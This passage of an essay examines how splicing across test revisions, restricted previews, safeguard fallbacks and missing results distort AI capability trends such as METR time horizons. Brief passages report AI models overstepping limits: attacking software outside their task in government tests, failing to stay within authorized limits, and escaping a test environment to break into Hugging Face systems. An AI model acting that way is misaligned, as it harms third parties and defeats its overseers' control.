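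A line fitted to the seven models in the earlier table illustrates the mechanism. It behaves much like METR's regression, which uses more models. The doubling time is 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones. If both versions of GPT-4 keep their old values and the other five models get their new ones, it is 163 days. All three fits use the same seven models, so the choice of models can't explain the differences.

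The size of the error depends on how far the old value is from the one that the retired model would have had on the new test:

spliced doubling time = days elapsed / (log₂ G − log₂ r)

G is the growth factor that the evaluator would have found by running both models on the new test, and r is the early model's old value divided by its new value. For GPT-4-0314, r is 5.4 / 3.5, or about 1.54, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.63. Splicing therefore subtracts 0.63 doublings from the 6.51 that took place.

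The same mistake causes a larger error over a shorter period, because there are fewer doublings. GPT-4-0314 and o3 are 764 days apart, and the doubling time between them is 149 days with both new values and 170 days with GPT-4's old one. The error is 14%, compared with 11% for the longer period. A study of recent acceleration is therefore especially prone to this error if its first model has only an old value.

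The evaluator doesn't know r, because finding it requires running the old model. They also can't safely copy it from another model, because r ranges from 0.64 for GPT-5 to 2.4 for GPT-4-1106 in METR's table. Even the two versions of GPT-4, released less than eight months apart, have quite different values.

### Separating the harness from the tasks

METR changed the tasks and the harness together, so a model's old and new time horizons alone don't show which change made the difference. To investigate this, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of those models on the new tasks in both harnesses as well. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

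| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | not reported |

Comparing columns that differ only in tasks or only in harness separates the two effects. For example, moving o3 to the new tasks while keeping the Vivaria harness raised its time horizon from 94 minutes to 116. Switching to Inspect then raised it only to 119, so the tasks seem to explain nearly all of the change.

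However, the effect attributed to each change can depend on which is made first. If METR had switched the harness first, o3's time horizon would have fallen from 94 to 78 minutes, and the new tasks would then have raised it to 119. GPT-4o's time horizon falls from 9.2 minutes to 6 whether the switch to the new tasks or to the Inspect harness comes first, and the second change lowers it to 5. The results therefore don't show whether the tasks or the harness mattered more for GPT-4o, and rounding to whole minutes makes the smaller differences uncertain.

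Time horizons are also a noisy way to compare harnesses, so METR compared each model's success rates task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, not even Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimated time horizon was 34% higher in Inspect. The average score was higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks. METR found no systematic pattern in the outliers and concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the revision.

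That conclusion is well supported for the newer models. It is less certain for older ones, because GPT-4o, the oldest model in the experiment, had the largest drop in time horizon in Inspect on the old tasks. GPT-4-0314's new value comes from Vivaria. If Inspect had lowered it by a sixth, as it did GPT-4o's on the new tasks, its time horizon would have been about 2.9 minutes and the doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 about 145 days rather than 151. The difference between Inspect and Vivaria might also help explain why GPT-4-1106's time horizon fell so much further than GPT-4-0314's, although random variation could too.

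An evaluator can run an experiment like this only on models that are still available. A model retired before the harness changed has a result only in the first column of the table. METR's early runs of GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview filled the third column, so METR could measure the effect of the new tasks on those two models but not the effect of Inspect.

### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fitted time horizon h and slope β should be the values that make a model's observed successes and failures most likely. METR's code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep a fit from following noise too closely, but METR had not intended this one to affect its results.

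The mistake tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster than it was. Fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR could correct the estimate even for o1-preview, which had been retired, by using its saved runs.

The doubling times that METR published in January predate this correction. If Claude Opus 4.5's value fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and GPT-4-0314's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would be 159 days instead of 151. The correction may therefore have reversed part of the apparent acceleration, about 40% in this example.

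### Which values can be compared

METR's results page keeps Time Horizon 1 and Time Horizon 1.1 as separate series, and anyone fitting a trend should do the same. The two are easy to mix up. In September 2026, an FAQ answer on that page still gave GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes), which is close to the 138 minutes in the old series and well below the 214 minutes in the new one.

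Values within the new series also differ depending on when METR published them. The January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are not comparable with those calculated after March 3, such as the 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The same applies to the values METR first published in February for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models. To compare models across these dates, an evaluator should take all values from METR's corrected data.

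Some models have only a value from the old suite. In January, these included Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. By late March, METR had fitted a curve for Claude Opus 4.1 on the new suite, which it could still do because Anthropic didn't retire the model until August.

METR has since revised its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged whether the evaluations were useful.

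By then, o1-preview, Claude Opus 4 and both GPT-4 versions in METR's table had been withdrawn from their developers' public services. METR could have results for these models on the added tasks only if it had run them before they were withdrawn or got special access. The missing GPT-4 results may matter little for very long tasks, which a model with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes would almost certainly fail. They would matter more if METR also changed tasks that take a few minutes, where GPT-4 sometimes succeeds.

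### How the splicing error compares with other uncertainties

Time horizons are imprecise even when every model takes the same test. One of the original paper's main authors writes in a METR (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The old estimate for GPT-4-0314, 5.4 minutes, falls within the new estimate's confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

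Other choices in the analysis also have large effects. When METR replaced its S-shaped curve with several reasonable alternatives, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate the strongest models' time horizons. Correcting for these errors would lower those horizons by about 30% according to one method, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

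The next table applies several of these errors to the January values for GPT-4-0314 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last row is based on *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

| Change | GPT-4-0314 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 min | 320 min | 151 days |
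| Old value for GPT-4-0314 | 5.4 min | 320 min | 167 days |
| Ends of Claude Opus 4.5's interval | 3.5 min | 170 to 729 min | 176 to 128 days |
| Ends of GPT-4-0314's interval | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 320 min | 129 to 178 days |
| Largest March correction to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 min | 256 min | 159 days |
| Both values 2.3 times too high | 1.5 min | 139 min | 151 days |

The splicing error is smaller than the change from moving either model's time horizon to an end of its confidence interval. But the two rows for those intervals overstate the trend's uncertainty, because they move one time horizon while holding the other fixed. Much of each interval reflects the choice of tasks, which tends to shift both time horizons in the same direction, so some of the error would cancel when we divide one by the other. In the last row it cancels completely. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's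 data, where doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even when the time horizons changed much more.

A splicing error doesn't cancel in this way because it affects only the models that kept their old values. An error in the human completion times can have a similar effect if it is larger for some tasks than for others. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which would lower the time horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

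Adding tasks reduces the ordinary uncertainty. On the old suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated time horizon, and on the new one it is 2.3 times. But more tasks don't reduce the splicing error, because models that have already been retired can't be run on them.

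## How restricted and unreleased models distort a trend

Restricted models leave gaps at the recent end of a trend, where a few points determine whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Developers hold models back in four ways, and each has a different effect on the point an evaluator plots.

| Restriction | Example | Effect on a plotted point |
|---|---|---|
| Only selected users can run the model | Claude Mythos Preview | Few people can measure it, and its date depends on whose access counts |
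| The developer sells one model with different safeguards | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The public version's score may include refusals or another model's answers |
| The developer shows a preview and later releases a different model | o3 preview and o3 | The score belongs to a model that never went on sale |
| The developer never releases the model | GPT-6.1 Astra | There is no point, or only the developer's own claim |

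Whether the effect is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A trend in what the public can use should include a model only from its release, while a trend in what developers can build should include it from the day it existed.

### Which date to plot

Months can pass between the end of a model's training and its general release. During that time, the developer's staff use the model, outside testers examine it, and a few customers may get it early.

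METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. At the start of April, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, through Project Glasswing, a program for strengthening software against AI-assisted attacks. METR published the model's time horizon on May 8. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but on June 9 it released Fable 5, which offers many of the same capabilities, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

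The choice between these dates can matter a great deal over a short period. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, had a time horizon of just under 12 hours, and METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, an increase of at least 0.42 doublings. Counting Mythos Preview from early April, about 60 days after Opus 4.6, gives a doubling time of at most 144 days. Counting it from June 9 gives at most 297 days, about twice as long. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable and Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

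As with splicing, the effect is smaller over a longer period. Over eight doublings, the same 64 days would add 64 / 8 = 8 days to the doubling time.

An evaluator should use the same kind of date for every model in a series. Plotting restricted models at their announcement and the others at their general release makes recent progress look faster than it was.

### How a growing delay changes the slope

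Suppose that the best model developers have finished by month s has a time horizon of

h = h₀ · 2^(s / D)

where h₀ is the time horizon in month 0 and D is the true doubling time in months. The public gets each model L months after the developer finishes it, in month t = s + L. If L is the same for every model, then s = t − L, and the trend that the public sees is

h = h₀ · 2^((t − L) / D)

This line is L months to the right of the true one but has the same slope. At any given moment, the developers' best model is ahead of the best publicly available one by a factor of 2^(L / D). With a two-month delay and a four-month doubling time, that factor is about 1.4.

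Now suppose that the delay grows by r months for each month of development, so that L = L₀ + r · s. Then t = (1 + r) · s + L₀. Solving for s and substituting it into the first formula gives

h = h₀ · 2^((t − L₀) / ((1 + r) · D))

observed doubling time = (1 + r) · D

If the true doubling time is 4 months and r is 0.25, the public sees a doubling time of 5 months. The table shows this example with an initial delay of two months.

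| Time horizon | Developer finishes the model | Public release, constant delay | Public release, growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | month 0 | month 2 | month 2 |
| 2 hours | month 4 | month 6 | month 7 |
| 4 hours | month 8 | month 10 | month 12 |
| 8 hours | month 12 | month 14 | month 17 |
| 16 hours | month 16 | month 18 | month 22 |

The points in the last column fit an exponential trend perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the delay was constant. When the public gets the model with a 16-hour time horizon in month 22, the developers' best model has a time horizon of about 45 hours.

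A shrinking delay has the opposite effect. If r is −0.25, a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 3. These values of r are large, since at 0.25 the delay grows by six months in two years. If it grew by only three months in that time, r would be 0.125 and the observed doubling time would be 4.5 months.

The delay may also change suddenly, for example when a developer introduces a longer security review. If the delay jumps from one month to three and stays there, the public trend pauses for two months and then continues at its old slope. An evaluator who fits a line only to the few models released around the jump may mistake the pause for a lasting slowdown.

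### What is known about the delays

Dividing an observed doubling time by 1 + r corrects it, but there is too little public evidence to estimate r. Developers rarely say when they finished training a model. The date of an outside tester's first result is sometimes known, which at least shows that the model existed by then.

The first outside result for o3 came in December 2024, about four months before the model's release in April 2025. Mythos Preview's limited launch came about two months before the release of Fable 5. Taken at face value, the delay fell by two months over about 16 months, so r would be about −0.13, and a true doubling time of 4 months would look like 3.5. But two cases can't establish a trend or even the sign of r, especially since they involve different companies and in both cases the public got a different model from the one early testers had.

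METR's update log shows that some models were ready well before their release. METR added o3 on the day OpenAI released it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. An evaluation takes far longer than that, so METR must have tested both models beforehand. In a progress report, METR (2025) also describes evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. These cases show only the minimum time between a model being ready and its release, because a developer may have used a model for months before giving it to METR.

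Other results took longer to appear. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. METR plots each model at its release date, so the delay doesn't shift the points, but it leaves the newest part of the plot incomplete for weeks or months.

The gap between limited and general access has narrowed in some recent cases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and did the same with the 5.2 versions in November. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organizations in September and planned to give it to paying subscribers over the following days. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI had delayed the model to strengthen its security, monitoring and controls. OpenAI made the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, available to subscribers and through the API on November 17,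 the day it announced the model, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). None of this shows how long the companies had used the models internally.

### A preview that differed from the product

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests. In December 2024, OpenAI invited it to test a preview of o3 on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

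OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview. It could read images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computation available for each question. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

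All these things changed together, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of them. The names of the settings are also confusing, because "low compute" for the preview meant staying within the leaderboard's limit, whereas "low" effort for the released model means using as few tokens as possible.

High effort would have been the natural setting to compare with the preview, but ARC Prize has no reliable score for it. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Depending on the other 63 tasks, its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, a range that includes both of the preview's scores. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answered tasks weren't a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and models using less computation also tended to fail the unanswered tasks. At medium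 effort, only seven answers were missing. Even if all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's.

An evaluator who records both the preview and the released model as "o3" can distort the trend in two ways. Plotting the preview's 88% in April 2025 wrongly suggests that a publicly available model had reached that score, since ARC Prize described o3 at medium effort, which scored 53%, as the strongest publicly available model it had tested. Connecting the preview's scores to that 53% shows a fall of 23 to 35 points in four months, although no model got worse. The preview belongs in the data as a separate, unreleased model, with the amount of computation recorded beside each score.

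### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards but the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Before a prompt reaches Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers screen it for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

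*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected evaluators. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The API returned a refusal for a flagged prompt unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback to Opus 4.8.

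When Artificial Analysis (2026) labels a score "with fallback," it means that it enabled this option and counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's result. The score therefore describes a combination of two models. For a test in which every task counts equally, three different scores are possible:

score with fallback = (1 − f) · a + f · b

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − f) · a

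underlying model's score = (1 − f) · a + f · c

Here f is the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, and a is the model's success rate on the rest. On the flagged tasks, b is the fallback model's success rate and c is the rate the underlying model would have achieved. Outsiders can't measure c, but the score with fallback can't differ from the underlying model's score by more than f, because the two scores differ only on the flagged tasks.

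On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as a fallback. The underlying model's own score must therefore be between 44% and 62%, apart from random variation. It is probably in the upper half, because the underlying model is generally stronger than Opus 4.8.

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the range is too wide to be useful. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked it second and 94th, respectively. The difference between the scores is f · b, so Opus 4.8 earned about 37.6 points of the higher score, and the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. On the Vals Index, which combines many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

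Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average poorly predicts the rate on any particular benchmark, as the following figures for Fable 5 show. The GDPval-AA figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Where | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (realistic office work) | 2% |
| Ordinary sessions, according to Anthropic | less than 5% |
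| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench | 100% |

The formulas work less well for long tasks, because the switch to Opus 4.8 can happen partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. With 35% of tasks affected, the overall rate should have been about 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%, so they may have weighted the tasks or defined the groups differently. They also compared other models with Fable 5 only on the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone. That treats the models equally, but it changes the benchmark, because many of the excluded tasks were in science.

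#### How the safeguards affect a series

Anthropic has since changed the underlying model, the classifiers and the fallback models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5, and the fallback models supplied about 4% of the output tokens. This can't be compared with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing.

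A model's benchmark score can rise when classifiers block fewer tasks, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, whether flagged or not, and the fallback model that handles flagged tasks can solve 45%. With 40% of tasks flagged, the combined score is 54%. If the developer then cuts the flagged share by 55%, to 18%, the combined score rises to 57.3%. If the evaluator instead counts refusals as failures, the same change raises the score from 36% to 49.2%. A trend based on either score would show a gain that came entirely from the change in the classifiers.

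InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its filters for dangerous requests when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. On tests that trigger those filters, the public model's scores could understate how much the underlying model had improved.

Developers' own comparisons can also exclude some tasks from a model's score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but Mynavi News notes that Fable 5.2's result excluded nine tasks on which it had switched to a fallback model. If GPT-6.2 Astra's result included those nine, the models were scored on different sets of tasks.

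Evaluators can adjust for a safeguard only if they can see it. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison reported that, after protests, the company apologized and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, a test of AI research skills could have produced a low score with no sign of the cause.

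For tests that rarely trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 is a reasonable substitute for Mythos 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that the two perform effectively the same in sessions without fallback. Fable 5 is not a substitute in cybersecurity, where the safeguards differ most. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity test, models try to rediscover 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. An outsider with an ordinary account could not run either model in that form.

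### Who gets to test restricted models

METR waits until a model is public before publishing its time horizon, but "public" doesn't have to mean available to everyone. When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, only selected partners had access to the model. METR labels the entry "early," so the version it tested may also differ from the one the partners received.

Metavert found on October 6, 2026, that the last logged update to METR's page was from May 8, although Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had come out since then. A reader who took the page as a complete record, despite METR's warning, might have concluded that the frontier had not advanced for five months.

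The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets access that the public lacks. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and Frontier Design. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked software that other systems depended on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3%. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work, so outsiders can't repeat this test under the same conditions.

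Outside researchers can check other results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the public model can complete without first writing out its reasoning. The estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's figure, from mathematics tasks alone, was 30 minutes. The agreement gives some reason to trust both, although the independent estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in that test.

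Outsiders without access to a model have to rely on what others publish about it. To examine whether Mythos Preview was a large advance in cybersecurity, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. It expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too, but most of the evidence was about the preview.

#### Data retention

An evaluator who has to keep test questions secret may be unable to test even a model on general sale. If the developer stores the questions, they might leak or end up in a later model's training data. ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree not to keep any data from its tests. METR needs the same guarantee for its private tasks, including when it runs open-weight models through a hosting company.

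Anthropic doesn't offer that guarantee for its most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as models whose prompts and answers the company keeps for at least 30 days, including when customers use them through other cloud companies. Anthropic says it keeps them for security, because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under these terms. The exclusion may not have lasted, because a later headline in The Decoder compares Fable 5 with Opus 5 on what appears to be ARC-AGI-3.

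Data retention can leave a model untested even when no safeguard blocks its answers. ARC Prize could have sent its private questions to Fable 5, but doing so might have made them less useful for testing every later model. Evaluators with public questions don't face this risk, so a new model can have many scores on public benchmarks and none on the private ones that are harder to train for.

#### Short and uncertain access

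Access can also end without much warning. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release on June 9. By June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as the highest-scoring model on its index but unavailable. Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8, the strongest model that people could still use, scored 56, so the top score that day depended on whether a withdrawn model counted. Anthropic later restored access, and its December schedule lists Fable 5 as active.

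Restricted models also have less protection against retirement. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for publicly released models. It deprecated Mythos Preview on June 9, and in early December the retirement date was still "to be announced." If METR wanted to run Mythos Preview on its newer tasks, it would need to arrange access with Anthropic before the model is retired.

### The security case for restriction

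Developers have good reasons to restrict some models. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, giving it to defenders a few weeks before everyone else lets them repair some of those flaws before attackers find them. Mozilla has used successive Claude models in this way on its Firefox browser. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

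OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its framework. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and OpenAI planned to give verified security specialists fewer restrictions through a program called Daybreak. Anthropic has similar verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

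The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. Epoch AI notes that some people have questioned the danger of Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and was released without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and the benchmarks may not measure what matters in a real attack. But if a public model really can do the same things, restricting Mythos Preview provides little protection.

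Developers can publish some results without compromising security. A score on a mathematics or office-work benchmark is almost useless to an attacker. AISI and METR have shown that outside organizations can test a restricted model without making it public. A detailed description of a successful cyberattack is more sensitive, but a success rate usually reveals much less than the method.

### Models that never reach the public

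Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from the public record, which goes from GPT-6 Astra in early September to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, the newer Astra scored 5.2 points higher. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement GPT-6.1 Astra had already achieved. If GPT-6.1 Astra was on the trend line, leaving it out makes little difference to the slope, but the public frontier stays flat for longer and then rises in one larger step.

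Some internal models become known only because something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Стандарт reports that a research model never intended for public release played the main part. The incident shows that the model existed and could carry out at least some kinds of attack, but it doesn't give evaluators a score to plot.

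Other unreleased models appear in a developer's account of its own progress. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, whereas an earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days. The newer attempt was about nine times as fast, but much of that could be due to differences in the number of copies, the software around them or the amount of human help. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much the model itself improved.

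OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model has left much more evidence. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a collection that OpenAI made public in October. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can confirm that a Lean proof is valid and that its formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. They can check the other papers by reading them, but OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

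So outsiders can establish that the model, perhaps with human help, produced particular results, but not how often it succeeds. The 722 papers are the ones OpenAI chose to publish, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems the model attempted. Outsiders also can't measure the cost of each result, try the model on their own problems, or give the same problems to an older model under the same conditions. A correct proof of a hard theorem shows that a system could solve that problem by the date of publication. To place the model on a trend, an evaluator would also need its results on a fixed set of problems, including the ones it failed to solve.

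## Which missing results bias a trend

The effect of a missing result depends on why it is missing and on what the evaluator wants to calculate. Some missing results only make a trend less precise, while others bias it upward or downward.

### Three classes of missing data

Statisticians divide missing data into three classes, following Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

Results are missing completely at random when chance alone decides which ones are absent. For example, an evaluator who can afford to test only 20 of 40 models might choose them by lot. The average score of those 20, or a trend line fitted to their scores, is less precise than it would be with all 40, but it is not biased.

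Results are missing at random when the chance that a result is missing depends only on facts the evaluator knows. The name is misleading, because such gaps can follow a strict pattern. When METR revised its tests, it skipped some models that had been far behind the frontier at release. It knew this from their earlier results, so the decision did not depend on how they would have scored on the revised tests.

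Results are missing not at random when the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after the evaluator accounts for all the known facts. This happens when a developer doesn't publish a test score because it is poor.

An evaluator can correct for results that are missing at random. Suppose ten models from 2024 would average 40% on a test and ten from 2025 would average 60%, so the average for all 20 would be 50%. If only two of the 2024 models have results but eight of the 2025 models do, the plain average is about 56%. Averaging each year separately and giving both years equal weight gives about 50%. However, if the developers of the 2024 models published only their good scores, the 2024 average is too high and reweighting can't correct it. Reweighting also needs some results from every group, so it can't be used if no 2024 model has results.

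An evaluator can't tell from the available scores alone whether results are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing scores. The evaluator has to find out why each result is missing.

### When a gap changes the frontier

The frontier is a running maximum, so a missing result changes it only if that model set a record. In that case, the frontier stays at the previous record until another model exceeds it. Missing results can therefore only make the frontier look lower or later than it was. Even results missing by chance can bias the frontier this way, although they would not bias an average.

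The highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was 130.0 until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. The next model to set a record was o1, on December 17. If we remove the two September models, the record stays at 130.0 until o1, and the jump appears 96 days late.

But a list of record-setters leaves out models that would have held the record if others had been missing. On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses for the index, score it between the June version and o1-mini. The next table uses their original scale and the models in their published list of examples.

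| Date | Release | Record with all models | Record without o1-preview and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | at least 2.16 | 1.81 |
| October 22, 2024 | improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 2.16 | 1.97 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

The September value is o1-mini's because the list doesn't include o1-preview. Without the two models, the frontier rises by a smaller step in October, 40 days late, and the rest of the jump follows in December. To work out how a gap changes the frontier, an evaluator therefore needs the scores of all the models, including those that never set a record.

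A three-month delay can hide a change in the speed of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. In the real scores, it found a break in April 2024, after which growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Only a few models have set records since then, so leaving out two of them could change both the date of the break and the growth rate after it.

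Any benchmark written after OpenAI retired o1-preview and o1-mini lacks results for them, unless someone with access to the weights runs them. A benchmark written in December 2026 would probably lack results for o1 too, so the jump would appear even later.

Other trends depend on models below the frontier. Suppose an open-weight model with a score of 2.10 came out on January 20, 2025. The first closed model to reach that score was o1-mini or o1-preview, so the open-weight model was 130 days behind. If both closed models' results are missing, the evaluator has to compare it with o1. This delays the measured frontier by about three months and reduces the measured lag by about three quarters, to 34 days.

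A price trend tracks the lowest price so far among models that reach a fixed score. Phi 4 was never near the frontier, but it matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond at a far lower price. Without its result, the price of that score would have appeared to fall later.

### Why the first and last models matter most

A trend line usually comes from a least-squares fit, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Its slope is

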